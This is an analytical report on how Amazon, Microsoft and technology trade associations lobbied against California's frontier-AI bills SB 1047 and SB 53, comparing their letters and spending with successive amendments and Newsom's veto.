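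A payment can sometimes be matched to one bill. Amazon also hired a sixth firm, Carter, Wetch & Associates, which listed only SB 1327, a bill on taxing "data extraction transactions" and giving tax credits to local news media. Amazon paid the firm $60,000 for April to June and $30,000 for July to September, so it's reasonable to say that Amazon spent at least $90,000 lobbying on SB 1327 in those six months. None of Amazon's firms reported working on SB 1047 alone.

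The reports show that Amazon's effort widened over the summer. Three of its firms listed SB 1047 for April to June, though one received no payment that quarter, and five listed it for July to September. In spring, Ballard reported contacting the governor's office only about alcohol policy. In summer, it added SB 1047 and five other bills. According to California Target Book, IBM's outside firm also reported raising SB 1047 with the governor's office, and it listed no other bill there.

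No committee analysis could have covered that lobbying, because the legislature holds no more hearings on a bill once it reaches the governor's desk. Amazon's position is also harder to guess than Microsoft's. The Markup does not mention a letter from Amazon, and the company could have hired more lobbyists to seek a veto, to change the duties on cloud providers, or just to find out what was going to happen. A veto or amendments seem the most likely aims, because Amazon's associations were asking for both and the company had its own reasons to dislike those duties. That is an inference from Amazon's interests, though, and the filings don't confirm it.

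### What the associations spent

The associations spent modest amounts by comparison on lobbying in Sacramento. According to the Tech Oversight Project, TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending about $200,000 in the first half of 2025, and CCIA reported $60,000. The group is a critic of the industry, so it has no obvious reason to understate these figures. They cover all of the associations' California lobbying, not only SB 53.

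In three months of 2024, Amazon paid five firms more than either TechNet or Chamber of Progress reported spending in six months of 2025. The comparison is rough, since the years differ and summer is the busy season. Payments from the same quarter allow a closer comparison. Chamber of Progress paid the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck $45,000 for July to September 2024, for work on ten bills including SB 1047. Amazon paid more than five times as much that quarter to firms that listed SB 1047. Chamber of Progress also had its own staff, and Amazon is a far bigger company with other interests, such as warehouses and alcohol sales, so the gap is weak evidence of which cared more about SB 1047. But the payments do show that Amazon had lobbyists of its own and did not need the association's for lack of them.

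CCIA's figures vary widely from year to year. It reported nearly $7.4 million for 2024, of which $7 million came from Google, according to LAist. Both organisations must report such a payment, Google when it pays and CCIA when it spends the money, so adding their totals counts the $7 million twice.

Very little of that money can have been spent on SB 1047. Google also gave $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. CalMatters found that the two associations together spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism. Some of Google's other lobbying that quarter concerned SB 1047, but the company didn't have to disclose how much.

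A computer industry group and a taxpayers' group ran the advertisements, so Google could stay in the background, as it later did with the Connected Commerce Council's petition on AB 566.

On SB 1047, the associations offered a similar service at much lower cost. CCIA and Chamber of Progress had reported lobbying on the bill since the quarter Wiener introduced it, according to California Target Book's *SB 976* (2024). They also opposed it openly, as did CalChamber (2024), which publicised its opposition in the week the bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Amazon also had lobbyists working on the bill, but its reports contain no argument that a journalist or senator could quote against it.

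NetChoice is nearly the reverse case. It signed the August 2024 veto letter, which an association can do at almost no cost, but the lobbying firm it was paying $60,000 listed only two bills for that quarter, AB 1949 and SB 976. NetChoice's own staff may still have lobbied on SB 1047.

Amazon and Microsoft therefore lobbied on SB 1047 directly as well as through trade associations, and Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers. The associations mainly let them oppose the bill publicly in someone else's name, though association staff also did detailed work, such as the May 2024 letter's objections to the duties on computing clusters.

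The two kinds of lobbying were not always separate. Amazon paid California Advisors $60,429 for July to September 2024, and CalChamber paid the firm $15,000 in the same quarter. The firm listed SB 1047 for both clients. Its report doesn't show whether the same lobbyist handled both accounts or what either client wanted the firm to say about the bill. If someone from the firm met with a legislator's office about SB 1047, the public record doesn't show whether they were representing CalChamber, which publicly opposed the bill, or Amazon.

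## California SB 1047: what the associations argued and what happened

Amazon's and Microsoft's filings on SB 1047 list the bill number but give no arguments. The associations' letters do give arguments, and readers can check each dated letter against the version of the bill then before the legislature. The date matters because Senator Wiener kept changing the text, and some objections were fair to one version but wrong about the next. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August 2024.

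### What the bill required in February and in August

The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform about as well as such a model. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or do $500 million of damage by cyberattack.

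A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but first had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained despite these measures.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both houses passed, has no safety determination. It required every developer of a covered model to publish a redacted protocol and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", the bill's term for the kind of catastrophe described above. A developer could train and test a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but could not release it or put it to other uses. California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an intermediate version from 3 July, helps to date the changes.

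| | Introduced, 7 February | Text of 3 July | Passed, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Same |
| Duty before training | Decide whether a safety determination is possible; if not, adopt safeguards | Protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" of safety | Protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care |
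| Shutdown capability | Required unless the developer makes the determination | Required | Required for models the developer controls |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| Reports on compliance | Certificates to a new state division | Certificates to the division under penalty of perjury | Signed statements to the attorney general |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
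| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | 10% of its training computation cost, then 30% | Same, but only after harm, theft or an imminent threat |
| Public price lists for cloud computing | Required | Required | Not required |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers. The audits are an exception, since Wiener added a yearly audit requirement and then made it start two years earlier.

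### The duties on cloud providers

The bill also imposed duties on hyperscalers as providers of computing power, even if they trained no frontier model of their own. These duties applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", a set of machines on a fast data-centre network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster with the minimum capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

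The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Under the version that passed, the operator needed written policies to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat both checks each time the same customer used that much computing power again;
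- keep the internet addresses, dates and times of the customer's access;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Wiener described this as a "know your customer" policy, like those of banks, which would help keep malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries from misusing AI. Few customers buy computing power on that scale. The best known, Anthropic and OpenAI, were already familiar to the cloud companies that had invested in them, so the paperwork for them couldn't have been much of a burden. The shutdown duty was a bigger demand, because a cloud company would have had to be able to switch off a customer's running product.

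CCIA (2024) published the coalition letter of 26 March, which CalChamber's lobbyist signed for eight associations. The associations called the cluster duties "intrusive, if not unreasonable". They complained about personal data, predicting which customers would deploy a covered model, and the emergency shutdown, and repeated these complaints in May. They also objected that the bill did not explain who "operates" a cluster, which could mean the owner of the machines, of the software that runs them, or of the rented portion.

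Later amendments resolved these complaints only in part. The version that passed still didn't define "operates", but it let operators ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's. By 3 July the question about a customer's intentions was whether it meant to train a covered model, rather than deploy one. That is narrower and probably easier to answer, since a customer might deploy a finished model in many ways. The shutdown duty remained, but the final wording limited it to resources the customer was using for models.

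The coalition's warnings became more dramatic over the same period. In its 8 May letter, the coalition added that federal agencies were already working on know-your-customer rules, and that conflicting state rules could have "catastrophic implications" for California's technology industry and American leadership in cloud computing. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a flyer urging legislators to vote no, warned that customers would leave American cloud providers.

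The flyer also told legislators that operators would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. That wording had been out of the bill for at least seven weeks. Someone had probably copied the passage from an earlier letter without checking it.

The maximum penalties for cluster operators fell much further than those for developers. In the July text, an operator that broke the rules faced the same maximum as a developer, 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that is about $10 million. The final version set separate maximums for operators of $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. For an ordinary first lapse in record-keeping, the maximum therefore fell by a factor of about 200. The attorney general could also have sought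 damages and court orders, and the text doesn't clearly rule out the larger penalty where an operator's violation caused harm.

The bill's pricing rule may have mattered more to the hyperscalers than any of this. Until at least July, the bill required cluster operators to publish a "transparent, uniform" schedule of prices. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, justified the requirement by arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and could use pricing to favour some AI companies over others. Its argument appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the hearing on 2 April.

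None of the associations' letters discussed below mentions the price-list requirement, but the bill's final text omits it. An association or a cloud company may have privately asked Wiener to remove it. The request may also have come from elsewhere, since Anthropic was negotiating its own amendments that summer. The public letters are therefore weak evidence of who secured the removal, which was arguably the most valuable change for a cloud provider.

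### The letters from March to August

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote first, on 11 March and in its own name. It argued that the bill should have targeted people who misuse AI instead of developers, that nobody could make the safety determination before training, and that the rules favoured established models over startups. It proposed no amendments but praised CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill would have created for researchers.

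Chamber of Progress also said the catastrophes in the bill had "no basis in reality". Committee staff replied in their analysis that leading figures in the field disagreed, and quoted AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill.

The eight associations behind the letter of 26 March were CalChamber, CCIA, SIIA, TechNet, and groups representing advertisers, manufacturers, market researchers and businesses that want limits on civil lawsuits. They argued mainly that AI safety was a federal matter. They wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body then working on standards, before considering safety protocols of its own. They also objected to the proposed Frontier Model Division, to penalties that could include deleting a model, and to requiring executives to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury.

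The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Land Title Association had joined by the time of the 8 May letter, bringing the number of signatories to ten (SIIA, 2024). The signatories warned the Senate Appropriations Committee that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars. They also went through each of the April amendments and argued that none helped. They conceded that the attorney general could now choose whether to sue, where the original text had required a lawsuit, but pointed out that the bill now allowed punitive damages. The Senate passed the bill later that month by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024).

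In late August, the associations began writing to the governor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the national business lobby, asked Newsom on 22 August to veto the bill if it passed. It called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and feared that it would discourage small businesses from using open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

CalChamber followed with a floor alert on 23 August, on behalf of itself and other organisations. It said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, and cited its members' voluntary White House commitments as a reason to prefer a national approach. But it acknowledged that recent amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training.

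Chamber of Progress then announced a joint veto letter, published by NetChoice (2024), on 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote. The eight signatories were Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council, Engine, Context Fund, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. Only one of them was also in CalChamber's coalition. They recognised that the bill's supporters had made amendments "in good faith" but thought it still regulated the wrong thing. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical".

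One of the signatories' objections was to the bill's use of the "average market price" of cloud computing to decide whether a model had cost more than $100 million. They said this average is hard to find because large customers get individual prices, incentives and discounts. The complaint is fair, although the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment. Individual pricing also explains why a hyperscaler would have disliked the uniform price lists.

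SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association wrote to Newsom on 30 August, after both houses had voted. They argued that the bill would expose developers to liability before there were standards for measuring the risks, and asked him to veto it so that the federal institute could lead.

In these seven documents, the associations objected in detail to individual clauses, but they always asked for the bill to fail and never offered to drop their opposition in return for particular changes.

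### BSA, the association Microsoft belonged to

BSA, by contrast, expressed "concern" in its letter of 1 April and recommended revisions without using the word "oppose" (BSA, 2024). The Senate committee's list of opponents the next day did not include BSA. The letter lists Microsoft as a member, but not Amazon.

BSA asked legislators for a substantially different law, one that would regulate high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and require risk management and impact assessments for those uses. It wanted separate duties for companies that build AI systems and companies that use them. It also asked legislators to narrow the bill's definition of "developer" and remove the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The reporting duty stayed in the bill, but the definition changed and by July covered only companies that trained or substantially fine-tuned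 a covered model.

BSA (2024) was more hostile in its letter of 11 June. It warned that the bill could stifle or even eliminate frontier development in California. But it also thanked Wiener for an amendment that made the shutdown requirement workable for open-source models, and asked him to keep it. BSA's member list now included OpenAI, which had not been on the April list.

Neither BSA letter mentions computing clusters, which is surprising given Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft may have been unable to interest BSA's other members, most of which sell business software, or it may have preferred to raise the subject in its own letter to lawmakers. CalChamber's coalition, which included three associations that Amazon and Google probably belonged to, did object to the duties concerning computing clusters. This contrast is only circumstantial evidence that those two companies cared about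 the issue.

### Could a developer judge a model before training it?

The coalition's sharpest argument in March was that the bill created a "catch-22", because a developer had to determine that a model was safe before training it but could only find out by training and testing it. The signatories concluded that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models.

The first half of the argument was sound, but its conclusion was wrong because the bill required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination, as staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out. Staff expected most developers to be unable to make one before training. Those developers could still train the model with the safeguards in place and test it afterwards.

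This reply would not have answered a weaker version of the objection. The original text did forbid developers to start training a model while an unreasonable risk remained, so they would have had to judge that risk before the model existed.

The coalition left the catch-22 argument out of its May letter. By then, Wiener had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The signatories called this "a distinction without a difference" because the test was almost the same and developers that failed it had the same duties as before. They were largely right, but the duties had never included a ban on training every model that failed the test. In June, BSA doubted that any covered model could qualify for the exemption.

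Wiener responded by removing the exemption. The July text also drops the ban on starting to train a risky model. All covered models were now subject to the safety duties, which BSA had not wanted, but developers no longer had to predict whether a model would be risky before training it. CalChamber was probably acknowledging this change when it referred to "the timing of training" in its August flyer.

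### Liability for other people's changes

The associations complained throughout that developers would be held responsible for what others did with their models. The early text justified this complaint. It counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model, and it required developers to prevent people from using modified versions to cause catastrophes. A company that publishes a model's weights can do little about later modifications.

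Wiener narrowed this in several steps. By July, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations counted as the developer of the result. The final version also required the fine-tuning to have cost more than $10 million. The shutdown duty covered modified versions only if the developer controlled them. The bill also excluded harm from information publicly available elsewhere, and harm from combining the model with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

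CalChamber told legislators in August that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs. It compared them to an engine designer held responsible for every car that someone later puts the engine in. In fact, the bill at that time made liability depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It directed courts to consider how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

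California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, as the Senate committee noted in its analysis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency. If so, the associations were partly objecting to a risk their members already faced.

But part of the objection still applied. A developer still had to take reasonable care over smaller modifications by other people, and no court had decided what reasonable care means for a model that anyone can download. Read literally, the final definition of a modified version covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning both used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That would leave out most cheap modifications, and may have been a drafting mistake. None of the associations mentioned it, though it is a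 better example of vagueness than many of those in their letters.

### Startups and the $100 million threshold

When Chamber of Progress argued in March that the bill would harm startups, the bill had no cost threshold. It covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The lack of a cost threshold was a real gap because training methods improve, and a small company might eventually have built such a model cheaply.

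Chamber of Progress's own objection was that the bill exempted models derived from existing ones, which it thought would entrench the companies that owned the originals. But the exemption would also have covered any startup that built its product on another company's model.

According to the committee's analysis, Wiener replied that the bill would affect only a "very small handful" of developers, whose models cost over $100 million to train, and that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties. The bill's text didn't guarantee this at the time, but it did by 11 June, when a letter from BSA described the $100 million threshold as part of the bill.

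After that, the claim that the bill would directly burden startups was very weak. NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, still told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August that the bill could stifle innovation, and pointed to more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised money since 2020. Hardly any of them can have been planning to spend $100 million on computing power for one model.

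CalChamber and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a better argument, that the bill would hurt startups indirectly. If liability persuaded large developers to stop publishing their models' weights, small companies would lose the free models they relied on. The threshold would not have prevented this, because the large developers would still have been subject to the bill. It is hard to say whether they would have stopped publishing. Companies have commercial reasons both to release models and to withhold them, and the associations offered little evidence for their prediction.

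The threshold also strengthened another of the coalition's objections. The signatories had argued since March that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, because a small model could be more harmful than a large one. Wiener added the minimum cost to protect startups, but it meant the bill would miss any dangerous model that was cheap to train. The final version let a state agency revise the threshold for computing power each year, but the $100 million could change only with inflation.

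### The other opponents and the veto

By August, Google and Meta had also criticized the bill in letters. OpenAI opposed it that month, arguing for federal rules instead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had been attacking the bill in public, and Wiener wrote to it on 1 July about its comments. The firm replied on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead.

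Newsom, a Democrat, probably found Democrats in Congress harder to ignore. Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight members of the state's congressional delegation then wrote to Newsom, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

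The associations cited these politicians in their letters. CalChamber quoted Pelosi, the U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and her colleague Ro Khanna, the joint veto letter quoted the eight members, and SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association mentioned them too. Industry lobbyists may have helped persuade some of these politicians in the first place, but the letters don't show that.

The legislature passed the bill despite the opposition, which had gained ground since May, when only one senator voted against it. According to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly voted 48 to 16 for it on 28 August and the Senate 30 to 9 the next day.

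Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave two main reasons in his message to the Senate. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. Second, it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

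Both reasons appear in the associations' letters. CalChamber's coalition had been making the point about size since March. The second reason is closest to BSA's letter of 1 April, in which BSA contrasted high-risk uses with writing recipes and drafting emails. BSA was the only association that had asked for a different bill instead of no bill.

Newsom rejected two of the associations' other arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, a view close to the joint veto letter's claim that the harms were theoretical. He also thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did not act, whereas CalChamber's coalition had argued from the start that the federal government should handle the subject. He did not object to the cluster duties or adopt the argument about liability for other people's modifications.

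The associations may have supplied the governor's reasons for the veto, but the objection about size was obvious and many critics made it, and a veto message doesn't necessarily give a governor's real motives. The associations' influence on the bill's text is no easier to isolate. For example, Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division after CalChamber's coalition, BSA and Anthropic had all objected to it, and only Anthropic was offering its support in exchange.

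## California SB 53: what the associations asked for and what was removed

In writing the main duties of SB 53, Senator Wiener drew on the report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The bill left out much of what the associations had opposed in 2024. It does not include a duty of reasonable care, a required shutdown capability or a new oversight board. It also places no duties on the operators of computing clusters, so a hyperscaler that only rents out computing power has no obligations under it. The associations still objected to much of what remained, and legislators cut a good deal of it in the first week of September 2025.

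### The experts' report

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report at length in its September analysis of SB 53. The report called for developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer, as a warning. It also recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protections and testing by outsiders.

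The experts thought computing power worked best as a first filter for deciding which companies to cover. They cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They also advised legislators to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

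The report did not endorse any bill, so both sides could quote it. Encode (2025), a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, argued in a letter that the bill carried out four of the report's recommendations. The associations quoted the report's passages on thresholds and keeping security details private.

### What the law requires

The text that Newsom signed, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The main duties are:

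- A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.
- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
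- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
- No frontier developer may silence or punish employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company.

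A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

Under the enacted law, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, including when the developer breaks its own framework. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report faces no such fine.

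Amazon and Microsoft earn far more than $500 million a year, so whether SB 53 applies to them depends on how much computing power they use to train a model. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as the only companies that met both thresholds. If that was right, the law did not yet apply to Amazon or Microsoft when Newsom signed it, though either could come under it with its next large model. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener also named neither company in its examples of developers whose voluntary commitments the bill would turn into law. Neither was an obvious target of the bill, which may be one reason neither took a public position on it.

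### Who registered a position

In its analysis for the hearing on 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these opponents:

| Position | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Oppose | BSA, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association (CTA), Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Los Angeles County Business Federation |
| Oppose unless amended | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet, Insights Association (market researchers) |

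Anthropic was the only large AI developer among the supporters, most of which were AI safety groups, unions and consumer organisations. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear on the lists.

Amazon and Microsoft both belonged to groups that opposed the bill, though. Microsoft was a member of BSA. Amazon was a member of TechNet and CCIA, and Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* also named it as a member of CTA and Chamber of Progress. Amazon therefore backed at least four of the nine organisations in some form.

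Nine is far fewer than the 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition to SB 1047, by the San Francisco Public Press' count. SB 53's narrower scope probably explains most of the difference, since it gave startups, universities and publishers of small open models much less to worry about.

BSA and CTA were not on the committee's list in July. After Wiener agreed to add yearly audits, CTA wrote to Newsom on 12 August and BSA wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 21 August. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) cited the audits as a sign that the bill had "moved in the wrong direction". The July attempt to strengthen the bill therefore seems to have prompted at least one of them to join the lobbying.

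The list of supporters and opponents for a single bill can also vary between documents. The Senate's floor analysis, with positions verified on 9 September, lists CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet under "opposition" without mentioning that they would accept an amended bill. It leaves Chamber of Progress off the list but reprints its arguments. It also does not list Anthropic, the only developer that took a side, as a supporter.

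Chamber of Progress's argument was also out of date. The group objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the bill no longer contained when the committee first quoted the argument in July. Senate staff were still reprinting the argument on 12 September.

### The demands and the amendments

Amendments expanded Wiener's bill in July and cut it back in September. LegiScan records them on 8 and 17 July and on 2 and 5 September. The first added the duty to publish frameworks, and the second added the audits. The committee's list of cuts does not separate the two September rounds, so the table below compares the 17 July text with the 5 September text, which became law.

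The demands come from the Business Software Alliance's August letter, CTA's letter to Newsom, and two letters from a coalition led by CalChamber. The coalition sent its first letter on 12 July, before Wiener added the audits, and its second in September, after most of the cuts. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet signed the September letter.

| What the associations asked for | Text of 17 July | Text of 5 September | Result |
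|---|---|---|---|
| No third-party audits (BSA, CTA) | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits | Met |
| Clearer, narrower definitions of danger (BSA, joint letter) | Separate definitions of "dangerous capability" and "catastrophic risk" | "Dangerous capability" folded into a narrower "catastrophic risk" | Mostly met |
| No reports of harmless access to model weights (BSA) | Report any unauthorised access, change or theft | Report only if it causes death or injury | Met, and more |
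| No free hand for the attorney general to decide who is covered (joint letter) | Attorney general can redefine "large developer" | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Met |
| Do not class contractors as employees (joint letter) | Protection for contractors who work on catastrophic risk | No protection for contractors | Met, and more |
| Short summaries in existing model documents (joint letter) | Detailed transparency report | Summaries, which can go in existing documents | Mostly met |
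| Less detail in public frameworks (BSA, joint letter) | Publish in "specific detail" | Publish the developer's general approach | Partly met |
| Penalties for serious failures, not paperwork errors (joint letters) | Maximums from $10,000 to $10 million | Maximum of $1 million for any violation | Mixed |
| 60 days to correct a violation (joint letters) | 30 days for a first minor violation | None | Refused |
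| More flexible deadline for incident reports (BSA, joint letters) | 15 days | 15 days, but developers can amend reports | Mostly refused |
| Cover risky models, not large developers (joint letters) | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Refused |

The associations also sought some broader changes that the final text did not make. As it had in 2024, BSA wanted a law about high-risk uses of AI instead of foundation models, and CTA wanted Congress to handle the subject. CalChamber's coalition asked legislators to state that a developer has no duties for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. It also wanted to let developers withhold confidential information without explaining why, and saw no need for a whistleblower law for one industry.

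### Audits and stolen models

BSA objected to the audits, arguing that no common standards existed for judging an AI system or choosing an auditor, and that auditors would need access to trade secrets and perhaps personal data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had anticipated the first objection in July, when it delayed the audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. The committee also compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

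Legislators removed the audits entirely. If immaturity was the main problem, they could have delayed the audits further or given a state agency time to write standards. The confidentiality objection would have applied in any year, but the July text let developers choose their auditors, and companies routinely give financial auditors sensitive information.

BSA rightly objected that a developer would have to report an incident if a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to model weights, even if the employee changed nothing. An exception for harmless accidents would have solved this narrow problem. The September text instead requires a report only when unauthorised access, modification or theft leads to death or bodily injury. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt or the theft led to another reportable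 incident.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's co-sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters before anyone is hurt because someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. A warning is much less useful if it comes only after an injury shows that this has happened.

The drafting seems to have been hurried, because the law's whistleblower section defines the same kind of incident more broadly, to include theft leading to property damage. Legislators may have had a reason for the difference, but the committee's analysis doesn't give one.

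The July text required developers to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds, but this requirement was also removed. The state may still learn of such a result from a transparency report or a summary of internal risks, but the developer does not have to report it as an incident.

### Contractors and other whistleblowers

In July, CalChamber's coalition objected that the bill redefined "employee" to include contractors, which it thought could cause trouble in later disputes over who counts as an employee. It suggested that the bill instead protect a "covered person", a term that would include both employees and contractors. Legislators fixed the labour law problem by leaving contractors out, which the coalition's letter had not asked for.

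The coalition wanted the whistleblower protections to cover fewer people. It complained that the July wording, which covered contractors "involved with" managing catastrophic risk, could include anyone who tested models. The final law protects only employees "responsible for" assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

SB 53 no longer stops a developer from ending outside testers' contracts for reporting a dangerous result, even though those testers may be the first to see it. Companies that use many outside testers benefit most from this change.

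The enacted text of SB 53 protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* overstated how much protection was removed when it argued that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. Employees who aren't covered can still use an older California law to report violations of SB 53, but they lose SB 53's protection when they report a danger that breaks no law.

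### Definitions, disclosures and fines

The amendments to the definitions closely follow the coalition's July letter. The coalition called the definition of catastrophic risk contradictory because it referred to both a "single incident" and a "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law keeps only the single incident. The coalition also objected to counting a model's ability to "assist in a cyberattack" and crimes committed with "limited human intervention". The final law covers cyberattacks and crimes only if a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight.

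The coalition also asked for exclusions for publicly available information, for harm to which a model had not materially contributed and, it seems, for federal operations, though the letter's wording on the last is garbled. It got all three. The final version of SB 1047 had already contained similar exclusions for public information and immaterial contributions, so Wiener could have included those two without the coalition's request.

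SB 53 matches the coalition's request even more closely on transparency reports. In July the coalition wanted developers to rely on model cards, which many already publish to describe a model's abilities and tests. It proposed adding only a high-level summary of evaluations and of any outside assessment. SB 53 now requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results, and to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, all of which they can do in a model card. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that the industry had helped make the disclosure requirements less detailed.

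BSA feared that requiring developers to publish their frameworks would give bad actors a "roadmap", and the coalition compared the requirement to making a bank publish the location of its security cameras. Developers could already redact details that would harm their security, which weakened this argument. Legislators kept the requirement but still softened its wording, and in September the coalition thanked Wiener for reducing the level of detail.

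Companies may also have disliked detailed publication because consumers could use the disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over deceptive business practices, a risk that lawyer Lily Li described to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft, such lawsuits could cost far more than SB 53's fines. The coalition had wanted the ban on misleading statements to cover only intentional or reckless ones. The final law instead exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which partly limits the risk.

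One amendment went against the associations. In July, the coalition had warned that developers should not become "beholden" to particular safeguards just because they had published them. The July text required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The final text adds "comply with" and lists failure to follow the framework among the violations that can bring a fine. However, the law now requires less detail than before, and a vague framework would be easy to comply with.

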